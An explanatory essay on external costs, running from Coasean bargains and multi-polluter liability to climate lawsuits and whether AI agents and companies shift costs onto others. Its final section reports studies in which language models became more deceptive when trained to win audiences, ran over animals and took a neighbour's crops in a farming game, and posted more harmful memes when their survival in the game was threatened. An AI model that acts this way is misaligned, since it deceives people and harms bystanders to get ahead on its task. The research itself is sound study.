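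Cheshire resembles the plot that Coase's farmer leaves empty, because it can be cheaper to move the victims than to stop the harm. But the deal covered only the villagers. People further away who were also exposed to the pollution received nothing and had no say. Even for the villagers, the price may not have covered everything they lost, because they had only one buyer.

Vittel had the opposite problem, with one victim and many polluters. The company sells mineral water, and fertiliser from nearby farms was adding nitrate to its spring. The farms were within the legal limit, so Vittel couldn't make them stop. It bought some of the farms and signed long-term contracts with 26 farmers, who agreed to use as little nitrogen fertiliser as possible. In return, Vittel gave them an upfront payment, an annual fee, technical advice and help with labour costs, and let them graze their animals on its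 land.

Vittel dealt with each farmer separately, so those who refused to sign didn't stop the others. An attempt to form a union failed because some farmers preferred to act alone. Farmers who hadn't yet signed lost bargaining power as their neighbours accepted. The deals also gave farmers a reason to cooperate that a new regulation would not have given them. More generally, Libecap argues that people who bear the cost of a restriction have little incentive to comply if others get all the benefit. Vittel could afford to pay because clean water was worth so much to its business, but a village with the same nitrate in its wells might not have been able to.

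Countries bargained over salt pollution in the Rhine. A French state-owned potash company, Mines de Potasse d'Alsace, was dumping waste salt in the river, which damaged farming and drinking water in the Netherlands. In the early 1970s it produced 30 to 40 percent of the salt, and firms in Germany and Switzerland also contributed. The four governments agreed in 1972 to compensate the company for the profits it would lose by dumping less. The Netherlands, the main victim, paid 34 percent, France paid 30 percent, and Germany and Switzerland paid the rest. The German and Swiss governments preferred this to making their own companies cut back.

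Four governments could bargain on behalf of millions of people, but the bargaining was still difficult, and at one point the Netherlands recalled its ambassador from France. The governments revised the agreement in 1991, after which the polluting countries paid 91 percent of the cost of reducing emissions. As with Coase's fence, it had become cheaper to deal with part of the damage on the victim's side, so a quarter of the money now went to purifying water in the Netherlands.

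New York City gets 90 percent of its drinking water from the Catskill-Delaware watershed, much of which belongs to other people. When federal standards became stricter, the city needed either new treatment plants or cleaner water from upstream, and cleaner water was cheaper. By 2010 it had bought, or paid owners to permanently limit their use of, 100,000 acres, a tenth of the watershed. The people who drink the water could hardly have negotiated this themselves. The city negotiated for them and could divide the cost among them, so nobody could enjoy the cleaner water while leaving others to pay.

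The council of Santa Maria, California, did the same on a smaller scale. It taxed residents who lived near a foul-smelling cattle feedlot and used the money to pay the owner to close it. The tax solved the free-rider problem, but it may also have charged some residents more than getting rid of the smell was worth to them. People can sometimes raise the money voluntarily, without a government. In 2016, flat owners in one New York building paid $11 million to stop a developer from blocking their view. The owners were few enough to organise. Those on higher floors stood to gain more and paid more, which probably made the deal easier to accept.

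Deals also need somebody to enforce them. Finland, with support from Norway and Sweden, spent a decade trying to help pay for cleaner smelters in north-western Russia. The effort failed, partly because of the chaos after the Soviet Union collapsed and partly because contracts there were so hard to write and enforce. A victim who pays in advance and then can't make the polluter keep its promise may end up worse off.

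### Does paying polluters invite threats?

If victims pay people to stop polluting, others may start polluting, or threaten to, to get paid too. The economist Stanislaw Wellisz joked in 1964 that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects" for anyone who could cause enough annoyance. Coase had seen the problem. In his example, a farmer would pay up to $6 a year to be rid of three steers, but up to $9, the cost of a fence, if he expected a herd of four or more. The cattle-raiser could therefore gain by keeping extra cattle, or by pretending to want them. Coase called these manoeuvres "preliminaries to an agreement" and said they would not affect the final size of the herd.

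That is true only if the manoeuvres cost nothing. If the cattle-raiser buys and feeds a steer just to frighten the farmer, the money is wasted even if they later reach an efficient deal. Coase excluded such spending from an earlier version of his argument, published in 1959, but didn't repeat the exclusion in the famous article. Defenders of the theorem reply that threats need no resources when transaction costs are zero, and that fully specified rights would prevent newcomers from demanding money. Both replies protect the theorem, but they are less helpful in a real town, where a convincing threat may be expensive and the law may allow anyone to open a factory.

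The economist Harold Demsetz offers another defence, that competition between people making threats would drive the price of each threat down to zero. This argument works if the victim needs only one of them to agree. It seems much less convincing for pollution, because paying one factory to stop does not stop the smoke from the next.

The problem remains if victims hold the right, since they can also exaggerate. Coase describes a strip of land that would cost $11 to farm and yield only $10 of crops. If cattle were sure to trample the crop and the cattle-raiser had to pay for it, planting the strip would lose the farmer $1 and the cattle-raiser $10. The farmer might plant it, or threaten to, hoping to be paid to leave it empty. Similarly, people could build houses beside an airport to claim compensation for the noise.

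Some deals make threats less profitable. A buyer can base payments on how much someone polluted before the talks began, so that polluting more brings no extra money. New York buys land or permanent restrictions on its use, so it shouldn't have to pay the same owner twice for the same promise. Neither method helps much against new polluters with the same right to pollute. If the hotel paid the factory $75,000 for a fix that cost $50,000, the factory would make $25,000. A second factory that expected to lose $10,000 a year on its products might then open in the hope of a similar payment. A tax on smoke would discourage it.

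## Can one firm be held liable for a harm that many caused?

A court can hold one firm liable for a harm that many caused, but it usually has to relax the normal test of causation or make the firm pay for only part of the damage. Under the normal test, a defendant caused a harm if it would not have happened "but for" what the defendant did. This works when one driver hits one cyclist, but it can fail completely with many polluters.

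Suppose ten firms are the only polluters of a lake. Each discharges 10 units of waste, and the fish die if the total reaches 60. The total is 100, so the fish die, and the people who fish there lose $1 million. If any one firm had discharged nothing, the other nine would still have discharged 90 units and killed the fish. Under the "but for" test, then, none of the ten firms caused the harm.

Under this test, adding a polluter can also free all the others from liability. If only six firms were discharging, the total would be exactly 60, and any of them could save the fish by stopping, so all six would be liable. If a seventh firm joined them, none would be liable, because the fish would die even if one firm stopped.

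### The substantial-factor test

American judges faced this problem in cases about fires. In Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway (1920), a fire started by a locomotive may have merged with another fire before it reached the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's supreme court held that the railway was liable if its fire was a substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. Other courts developed this into the substantial-factor test. A jury could easily decide that a tenth of the waste in a lake is substantial, but the test doesn't specify how much is enough, so another jury could disagree.

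The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact test in 1985, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. In the lake, any six firms were enough, and each firm was necessary to every set of six that included it, so all ten count as causes.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises American case law, adopted a similar rule in 2010. In one of its examples, three people lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road and it goes over, though the force of any two would have been enough. Under the rule, all three are causes of the fall. The Institute excuses people whose contribution was trivial, so courts still have to decide how small a contribution must be to count as trivial.

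### Joint and several liability

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect their whole loss from any one of the firms that caused it. That firm can then try to recover the others' shares from them. In Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company (1952), two companies that had not acted together each had a pipeline leak salt water into a man's lake, which killed his fish. Texas courts had previously required victims to prove how much of the damage each polluter did, and he had no way of doing that. The state's supreme court abandoned that requirement for injuries that can't be divided, and made each company liable for the whole loss.

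This spares victims an impossible task, but it can be hard on the firm that pays. If seven of the ten firms at the lake have gone bankrupt, the remaining three owe $333,333 each for waste that came mostly from other firms. Victims also have a reason to sue whichever firm is richest, however little it discharged. After Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos maker, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, lawyers sued companies with weaker and weaker connections to asbestos. Most American states have since restricted joint and several liability, which leaves victims to bear more of the bankrupt firms' shares.

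When every firm is solvent and pays an equal share, the rule can give firms good incentives. Suppose stopping costs a firm $80,000. With all ten discharging, each owes $100,000, so stopping is cheaper. As firms stop, the shares of the rest grow, so more stop until only five still discharge. The fish then survive and nobody owes anything. The five firms that stopped have spent $400,000 in total to prevent a $1 million loss, which is the least it could cost to prevent.

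If stopping cost each firm $120,000, all ten might pay their $100,000 shares of the damage and carry on, even though five of them could save the fish by stopping, at a total cost of $600,000. This can happen because equal division charges each firm for only a tenth of the damage, while five firms stopping together would prevent all of it.

### Market-share liability

Every firm at the lake contributed to the damage. In other cases, only one firm harmed the victim, and nobody can tell which. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired at once and a pellet hit their companion in the eye. The Supreme Court of California held both liable unless one could show the pellet came from the other's gun.

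Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980) raised the same difficulty with about 200 manufacturers that might have been responsible. Doctors had prescribed women a synthetic hormone, DES, to prevent miscarriages, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. The same court ruled that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it had not made her mother's pills.

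A maker will often pay a woman it never harmed, but its total payments can still match the harm it caused. Suppose 1,000 women each lost $100,000 and one company sold a fifth of the pills. It probably harmed about 200 of them, causing $20 million in damage. Under the ruling, it pays each of the 1,000 women a fifth of her loss, which also comes to $20 million.

Courts have since disagreed about market-share liability. In 1988, California's supreme court decided that each maker owes only its market share of the damages, so a woman who sues the makers of 70 percent of the drug recovers 70 percent of her loss. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and made companies pay even if they could prove that the mother had not taken their pills. The supreme courts of Missouri, Iowa and Illinois rejected market-share liability altogether.

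Market-share liability has spread little beyond the drug DES because it requires equally dangerous products and reliable records of how much each firm sold. Lead paint met neither condition well, since the amount of lead varied and a house might have coats from several decades. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to apply the method to lead pigment in 1997, though Wisconsin's allowed a similar approach in 2005.

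### The ethics of small contributions

Moral philosophers have debated the same puzzle. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the current through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one press makes, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly, even if their own press harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Wright's legal test uses much the same idea.

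In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that if many acts together do harm, there must be some point at which one more act makes things worse. A person who doesn't know where that point is risks reaching it, so the act has an expected harm. Suppose nobody knows how many firms it takes to kill the fish, and every number from one to ten is equally likely. A firm that expects the other nine to discharge then has a one in ten chance of making the difference. The expected harm of its discharge is one-tenth of $1 million, or $100,000, which equals its share of the total.

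Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that there may be no such point, because "in agony" is vague and there need not be a single press that puts a victim in agony. Nefsky also objected that even where a threshold exists, the expected harm need not be close to a proportional share, because people may have good evidence that they are far from the threshold.

The second objection is particularly serious when firms compete. If everybody knows that 60 units will kill the fish, a firm makes a difference only when exactly five of the other nine discharge. If each of the nine has a 50 percent chance of discharging, the firm has about a 25 percent chance of making a difference, and its expected harm is $246,000. If each has a 90 percent chance, the firm's chance of making a difference falls below 1 percent and its expected harm to about $7,400. Competition tends to push every firm towards the cheap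 and dirty method, so Kagan can attribute less expected harm to any one firm as the problem gets worse.

Nefsky later suggested that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided the outcome is still open. A firm that stops discharging while the fish might yet survive helps to save them, even if others had already done enough to save them. This gives the first firms a reason to stop, but much less of one to a seventh firm that arrives after six have already dumped their waste. Parfit could still object to the seventh firm's conduct, but would have to explain what is wrong with joining a set of acts that has already caused the harm.

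### Tracing heat damage to one producer

Climate change has far more contributors than the lake, but it is an easier case in one way, because heat damage increases fairly steadily with emissions. Removing one large producer's emissions therefore changes the outcome. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) estimates the size of that change.

They first run a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with the world's actual emissions, and again without the emissions from one company's fuel. The difference is the company's contribution to global warming. For Chevron it was about 0.025°C in 2020, out of a total of more than 1°C. They then use patterns from 80 simulations by more detailed models to work out how much hotter the company's emissions made the five hottest days of the year in each region. Finally, they apply an estimate of how such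 heat affects economic growth. In tropical regions, an extra degree on those days reduces growth by more than 1 percentage point, although incomes recover after two or three years.

By this method, extreme heat caused by the emissions of 111 fossil fuel and cement producers cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 percent range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Saudi Aramco's share was $2.05 trillion and Chevron's was $1.98 trillion. Each percentage point of global emissions since 1850 accounted for about $834 billion.

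Estimates for single heatwaves are less certain. Chevron's emissions added an estimated $28.8 billion to the cost of the 2012 heatwave in the United States, with a range of $4 billion to $61 billion. For the 2010 heatwave in Russia, the estimate is a loss of $2.8 billion, but the range is from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

Callahan and Mankin's claim that the scientific case for climate liability is "closed" seems too strong, because they hold the global oil trade constant. If Chevron had never drilled, its rivals would have sold some of that oil, just as other countries pump more when OPEC holds back. The calculation therefore measures the harm from Chevron's emissions, which is probably larger than the harm the world would have avoided without Chevron. A court might not care, since a thief is liable even if somebody else would have stolen the wallet. But the distinction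 matters a great deal to an economist estimating how much harm a lawsuit could prevent.

The figures also include emissions from customers burning the fuel. Those customers helped cause the same damage, so charging both them and the producer in full would count it twice. The calculation leaves out the benefits of the energy, which Callahan and Mankin acknowledge courts may have to weigh.

A company's share of the losses also depends on the date from which courts count emissions. A company responsible for 5 percent of emissions since 1850 would account for $4.2 trillion of losses. If courts counted only emissions since 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists made their first reported successful projection of warming, the figure would be $3.3 trillion. If they counted from 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus, it would be $2.5 trillion. The victims suffer the same losses whatever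 the company knew, even if it may seem unfair to charge a company for harm that nobody understood at the time.

### A Peruvian farmer against a German power company

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake in Peru. In 2015 he sued the German electricity company RWE, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers and increase the risk of a flood. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts RWE's share of emissions since the Industrial Revolution at 0.38 percent. Lliuya asked RWE to pay roughly €17,000, the same share of the cost of protecting his property.

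The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025 but accepted most of the reasoning behind it. RWE had argued that its contribution was negligible. The judges compared it with the contributions of other emitters and found it large, since one study ranks RWE 42nd among the world's biggest emitters. They also held that the company could have known of the danger since the mid-1960s, and that its government permits did not oblige the people it endangered to put up with the harm. CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* notes that under the relevant section of the German Civil Code, a company must pay to remove such a threat whether or not it was at fault.

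Lliuya lost because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property within 30 years at only 1 percent. His side wanted to multiply this by two to four to allow for further warming, but the judges said the risk would still be too low. An economist would count a 1 percent chance of losing a house as a cost equal to 1 percent of the house's value. Under this ruling, a risk that small creates no liability, so a company that imposes small risks on a great many people might not have to pay until some of them lose their homes.

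Charging RWE only for its own share made the claim easier to defend as fair, but Lliuya would have had to win against more than 260 companies of RWE's size to cover the whole cost of protection. The case against RWE alone took almost ten years.

Governments may also face claims. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that countries have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that subsidising fossil fuel production or failing to control it may breach that duty. A country that suffers as a result can hold each responsible country to account separately, and may be owed compensation if it can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and its loss. The judges thought this link was harder to show than for local pollution, but not impossible. Their opinion isn't binding, and they didn't say how to divide compensation among the responsible countries.

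### Climate suits in American courts

In 2011 the US Supreme Court blocked states and environmental groups from suing power companies under federal law to make them cut carbon emissions. Climate plaintiffs turned to state law. Claims Journal's *Facing Climate Lawsuits, Big Oil Again Turns to Supreme Court* (2026) reports that nearly 60 state and local governments have now sued fossil fuel companies, based on figures Exxon and Suncor gave the court. None of these cases had reached trial by September 2026, according to Climate Solutions News' *Supreme Court to Open Term With Climate Liability Case Against Exxon* (2026).

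Some of the complaints use the doctrines that courts developed for fires and polluted lakes. In one complaint that Callahan and Mankin quote, Puerto Rican municipalities call the defendants "more than a substantial cause, jointly and severally" of the hurricanes that hit the island in 2017. So far, though, judges have mostly considered whether state courts may hear such cases. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Plaintiffs Push New Cases Forward Despite Year of Losses* (2026) reports that judges in Maryland, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and elsewhere dismissed several in 2025, largely because the plaintiffs could not attribute their harm to emissions within their own state.

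Colorado's supreme court ruled the other way that year and let the city and county of Boulder proceed against Exxon and Suncor. The companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. It must decide whether federal law rules out such claims and whether it has jurisdiction at this stage. Boulder argues that it doesn't, because the case is "far from final judgment", according to the National Constitution Center's *Climate change lawsuit to kick off Supreme Court's next term*. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, and if the other eight justices split evenly, the Colorado ruling will stand. The court had not ruled by late October, according to Resilience's *U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether climate suits can go forward* (2026).

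Saikrishna Prakash, a law professor who supports the companies, told an audience before the hearing that if Boulder can hold these two liable, it can do the same to thousands of others. Law360's *Justices Fret Any Climate Tort Ruling Will Open Pandora's Box* reports that the justices acknowledged fears of almost limitless litigation but had trouble distinguishing climate cases from those over tobacco and opioids.

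Other cases are moving ahead in the meantime. Multnomah County is suing oil companies and trade associations over harms including the 2021 heatwave and seeks more than $51 billion. On 2 November 2026 an Oregon judge denied all but one of more than 20 motions to dismiss the suit. *Oil Giants Lose Bid to Kill Multnomah County's $51 Billion Climate Lawsuit* (Megaw, 2026) explains that the judge distinguished the emissions themselves from the companies' alleged failure to disclose the risks. That helped the county overcome the argument that federal law covers emissions crossing state borders.

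But to prove a claim about deception, the county also has to show that people burned more fuel because the companies misled them. Callahan and Mankin's figures cover the damage from everything the companies sold, and the damage from that extra fuel may be much smaller.

### What liability needs in order to deter

A firm has a reason to prevent harm only if it expects to pay for the harm. Suppose a firm at the lake would owe $100,000 if it lost in court and could avoid the harm for $80,000. If the victims have only an even chance of tracing the waste, suing and winning, the firm expects to pay $50,000, so it keeps discharging. Courts could correct for this by doubling the damages, but they would need to know the odds, and the firms they held liable would also be paying for harm done by firms that weren't caught.

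The firm also has to be able to pay the judgment. A firm with $60,000 of assets can't lose more than that, however large the judgment, so it won't spend $80,000 on prevention. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. A large company can create the problem deliberately by putting its most dangerous operations in a subsidiary with few assets. Governments can respond by requiring insurance. Courts can respond by attributing the subsidiary's actions to its parent, as the Hamm court did when it attributed a subsidiary's emissions to RWE.

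Finally, liability depends on victims suing. People who have not been born yet cannot sue, and few others would spend ten years in court for €17,000. Even when many victims do sue, much of the money may never reach them. The RAND Corporation estimated in 2005 that asbestos victims had received only about 42 cents of every dollar that companies and insurers spent on the litigation.

Governments can also stop victims from suing. In 2024 New Zealand's supreme court allowed Michael Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, to take seven large companies to trial over their emissions. The country has since enacted a law to stop climate litigation, according to Barry and Tigre (2026) in *Climate Litigation Updates (August 31, 2026)*.

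In 2024, Vermont and New York became the first states to pass climate superfund laws, which charge fossil fuel companies for part of the cost of adapting to climate change so that victims don't have to sue. Georgetown Law's *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* explains that the states modelled these on the federal law for cleaning up toxic waste. The charges depend on past emissions, so a state doesn't have to prove that a particular company caused a particular flood. The charges can't change those emissions, but companies could become more careful if they expect similar charges in future. Opponents are challenging both laws in court.

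## Is there evidence that AI agents and AI companies shift costs onto other people?

AI companies shift some costs onto other people. The programs that collect their training data overload websites that get nothing in return, and some households help pay for power lines that serve data centres. There is less evidence about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, often on behalf of a person or firm. In experiments, groups of agents often ruin a resource they share, but the losses usually fall on the agents themselves.

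### Agents that share a resource

Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. Five agents, each run by a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), fish the same lake for up to 12 months. The fish they leave double each month, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month forever. Most groups emptied the lake, and even the best model kept its resource going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. In another version, the agents own factories that pollute a river. Unlike on the Androscoggin, nobody lives downstream, and the pollution harms only the factories, by limiting what they can produce later.

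In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which AI agents begin to over-use a shared resource. Four copies of an AI model each ran a household that had spare electricity by day and needed more at night. They shared an energy reserve that refilled according to the same equation as the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model. Together, the households needed 11 kilowatt-hours a night more than they produced. When the reserve could replace at least that much, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept it healthy. When it could replace at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, although they could have saved it by switching off some appliances.

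Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested households in the same situation would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's electricity 5 percent less than the previous round's, but would drain it almost exactly as Grok did if they valued it 10 percent less. The models were instructed to keep their own electricity running for as long as the simulation lasted, so they were failing at their task. Letting the models reason longer helped Gemini a great deal but did not help GPT or Grok.

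Agents can also waste a resource by leaving it idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the recovered server could take six jobs while the other could take two. After seeing proof that the recovered server worked, all nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it, so three jobs failed while the other server sat idle. All five models in the study left some capacity unused in this way.

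This was not a Nash equilibrium, because any one of the nine agents could have switched to the idle server and been certain of success, instead of having a two in three chance. A mill that stops dumping waste, by contrast, loses money. The agents seem to have failed because copies of one model with the same information tend to make the same choice. For two of the models, giving each agent a different number, without saying what to do with it, was enough to spread the jobs out. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) also blame similarity between agents. When they prompted agents in GovSim to work out a division of labour from their roles, the group's total gain was 400, compared with 207 when the agents tried to predict each other's moves.

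Incentives matter more in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for three games, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher earners. In a game about a shared resource, groups of four ended up with 91 percent of the possible welfare, on a scale where 0 is the worst outcome and 100 the best, while groups of 64 ended up with 15 percent. In a game where players contribute to a common fund, the figure fell from 65 to 4 percent.

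Group size matters because each unit that a player contributes to the common fund doubles in value and the whole group shares it equally. The contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four, but only about a thirtieth of a unit in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who do well enough for others to copy them. Willis's team also tested fixed mixtures of strategies in groups of up to 256, and welfare generally fell as the share of selfish strategies grew. But the selfish strategies came from prompts that asked for selfishness, so the study is better evidence of which instructions would spread than of how the models behave by default.

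Whether more sophisticated agents overload a shared resource more or less often can depend on how scarce it is. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. When there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, groups of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that decided by a weighted coin toss. When there was room for more, the learning groups almost eliminated overload. This is weak evidence about current agents, because the models were tiny and old (one was GPT-2) and only continued a string of digits, which other software turned into decisions.

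### Unequal power and self-made rules

Four AI agents with equal power can often share a resource without using it up. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested this with a $120 pool that could double each round, up to its original size. With five of the six models in the main results, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in every run. When Borah made one agent a "king", which chose last and could take everything that was left, the pool never lasted all 12 rounds with four of the six models.

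Taking $3 from the pool earned the taker 1 point, while leaving it there earned each of the four agents 0.75 points. A king who took another $3 gained 0.25 points, and the other three lost 2.25 points in total, not counting the effect of a smaller pool in the next round. This is closer to a one-way external cost than anything in GovSim, although the king's victims also used the pool.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents write and vote on laws for their fishery. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent, though the difference could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, laws made almost no difference. Agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but then voted the proposals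 down.

Their reluctance depended on how the choice was presented. Rehm replayed one expulsion law many times with small changes. It won approval 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the member who would be expelled immediately, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in a future crisis. Pollution often resembles the second case, because when a firm decides to pollute, nobody knows yet who will be harmed. However, those facing expulsion in Rehm's experiment were members of the group and could vote.

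### What a test with bystanders would need

In nearly all these simulations, the harm is a mutual external cost, as when fishing boats leave less for each other. To test whether AI agents would treat outsiders as the mills treated Lewiston, researchers would need to include someone who is harmed by the agents' choices but has no part in them. The agents would need a harmless option that costs them something, and rivals who could win their customers by choosing the harmful one. The researchers would also need to run the same task without rivals to see how much of the harm comes from competition. Bartling and Weber's market for clean and dirty products already has most of these features, and AI agents could play the firms.

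*CEO Arena* (2026), in which eight AI systems run competing companies, has a section on "externalities" that measures how one company's arrival changes the others' results. When a model named Sol replaced a simple rule-following program, its own company did about $132,000 better on average, while the market as a whole did about $90,000 worse. But if a company loses money because a competitor takes its customers, that is a pecuniary effect, like the lacemaker's loss, and would not count as shifting costs onto third parties.

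### Models trained to win an audience

Competition can also affect a model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and the training favoured the messages they chose. The title refers to an essay in which Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, stands for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

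The table shows results for one of the two training methods. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained original, minus 50 percentage points. The last two columns give the share of messages that misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Contest | Model | Gain | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
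| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The study's best-known figures make the effect sound larger and neater than it was. El and Zou report that a 7.5 percent boost in engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, which is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent in the table. They also pair a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation. In the last two pairs, the gain and the deception come from different training runs. The "sales" and "votes" are also points of win rate in a contest between two messages, so the result does not mean that a real company would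 sell 6.3 percent more.

In one test, the gains carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch 56 percent of the time. But if a rival seller did the same training, the two would probably be back to about half the customers each, and the customers would see more false claims from both.

Those customers are buyers in the market where the deception takes place, so they are not third parties. The social media users are also participants. Disinformation can also harm people who never saw a campaign message, since they have to live under whoever wins the election, but the experiment measured only the messages.

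### Experiments in which outsiders are harmed

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), a farming game, comes closer to testing how models treat bystanders. Nine models each drove two tractors to harvest corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually took 2 units of fuel. The tractors never ran out of fuel. The models almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood how to steer around obstacles.

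When the instructions said that the crew's "morality" would count towards its score, the share of animals the models drove over ranged from 0.4 percent (GPT-5.6 Terra) to 98.8 percent (GPT-4o mini). Without that line, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over at least 84 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17 percent of the animals when going around each one used 1 unit of fuel, and 39 percent when it used 8 units.

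The models could also take corn from a neighbour, a third party whose field was closer to the barn. Every model did, taking on average between 1.9 and 4.3 of the neighbour's five crops per shift, and the line about morality made no significant difference. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the animals fared better because the game stopped the tractor and spelled out the choice each time, whereas the neighbour's crops only appeared in a list of places to go. Most external costs are more like the corn, because nothing prompts a mill owner, for example, to consider the town.

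Dewatripont and Tirole's model of competing firms treats an owner's concern for others as fixed. In these AI models, one line of instructions could change that concern from almost none to almost complete, and four lines about how to operate the tractor raised Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3 to 18 percent. Whoever deploys an agent writes its instructions, so a company could choose how much its agents care about outsiders while still facing the same pressure to cut costs. The game did not include that pressure, because the two tractors worked as a crew.

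*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) added a threat to the agent's survival. Ten models picked memes to post on simulated social media and earned points for upvotes. Some memes contained slurs, mocked people with disabilities or spread lies about public figures. When the models had to hit a target to stay in the game, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39 to 61 percent. The people in the memes are third parties to the agents' contest, but the study counted posts and did not measure those people's losses.

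Rivalry had a less consistent effect than the threat of elimination. In a tournament where all ten models competed, four chose harmful memes less often than they had when playing alone without pressure, and six chose them more often. The comparison is rough because the tournament also changed the payoffs. The three models that chose the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, because the designers had made harmful memes a bad bet, with a 30 percent chance of removal. In the clothing industry that Shleifer describes, hiring children does save money, so a similar tournament there might favour the worst firm.

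Sakib and colleagues also conclude that punishment did not deter the agents, because the agents chose a harmful meme 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent of the time otherwise. But the agents that posted the most harmful memes were also removed most often, so much of that gap may exist because the punished agents were already more likely to post harmful memes.

### Crawlers and the websites they visit

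AI companies gather much of their training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers. Bots made about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those in nearby data centres. Crawlers also download obscure pages, which Wikimedia has to send from its central data centres at greater cost.

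Smaller sites have fewer ways to cope with crawlers. Read the Docs, which hosts instructions for open-source software, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of files in May 2024, costing the site more than $5,000 in bandwidth. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fending off crawlers took between a fifth and all of his working time in any given week. In the title of his post, he asked AI companies to stop "externalizing" their costs onto him. Willis and colleagues mention crawlers that accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline.

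These are external costs, because bandwidth and staff time are real resources that site owners pay for without having any part in the decision to crawl. The only doubt is whether they consented, since anyone who puts a page online expects visitors, including search engines that send readers in return. But many sites publish a file listing the pages crawlers should not visit, and DeVault and others found that crawlers ignored it. Crawlers often identify themselves as ordinary browsers, so site owners can't always tell which company sent them, or whether it was an AI company.

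The companies don't need to collude for this to happen. Each wants the data whatever the others do, and programming a crawler to avoid repeat downloads takes effort that mainly benefits the sites it visits. Each crawler adds its own load, so a company can't excuse its crawling by saying that a rival would do it anyway. Some site owners have started blocking crawlers or charging for access.

### Data centres and electricity bills

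Data centres used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and AI has increased their demand since then. They can raise household bills by driving up the market price of power or by needing new equipment that other customers help to pay for, though only the second is clearly an external cost.

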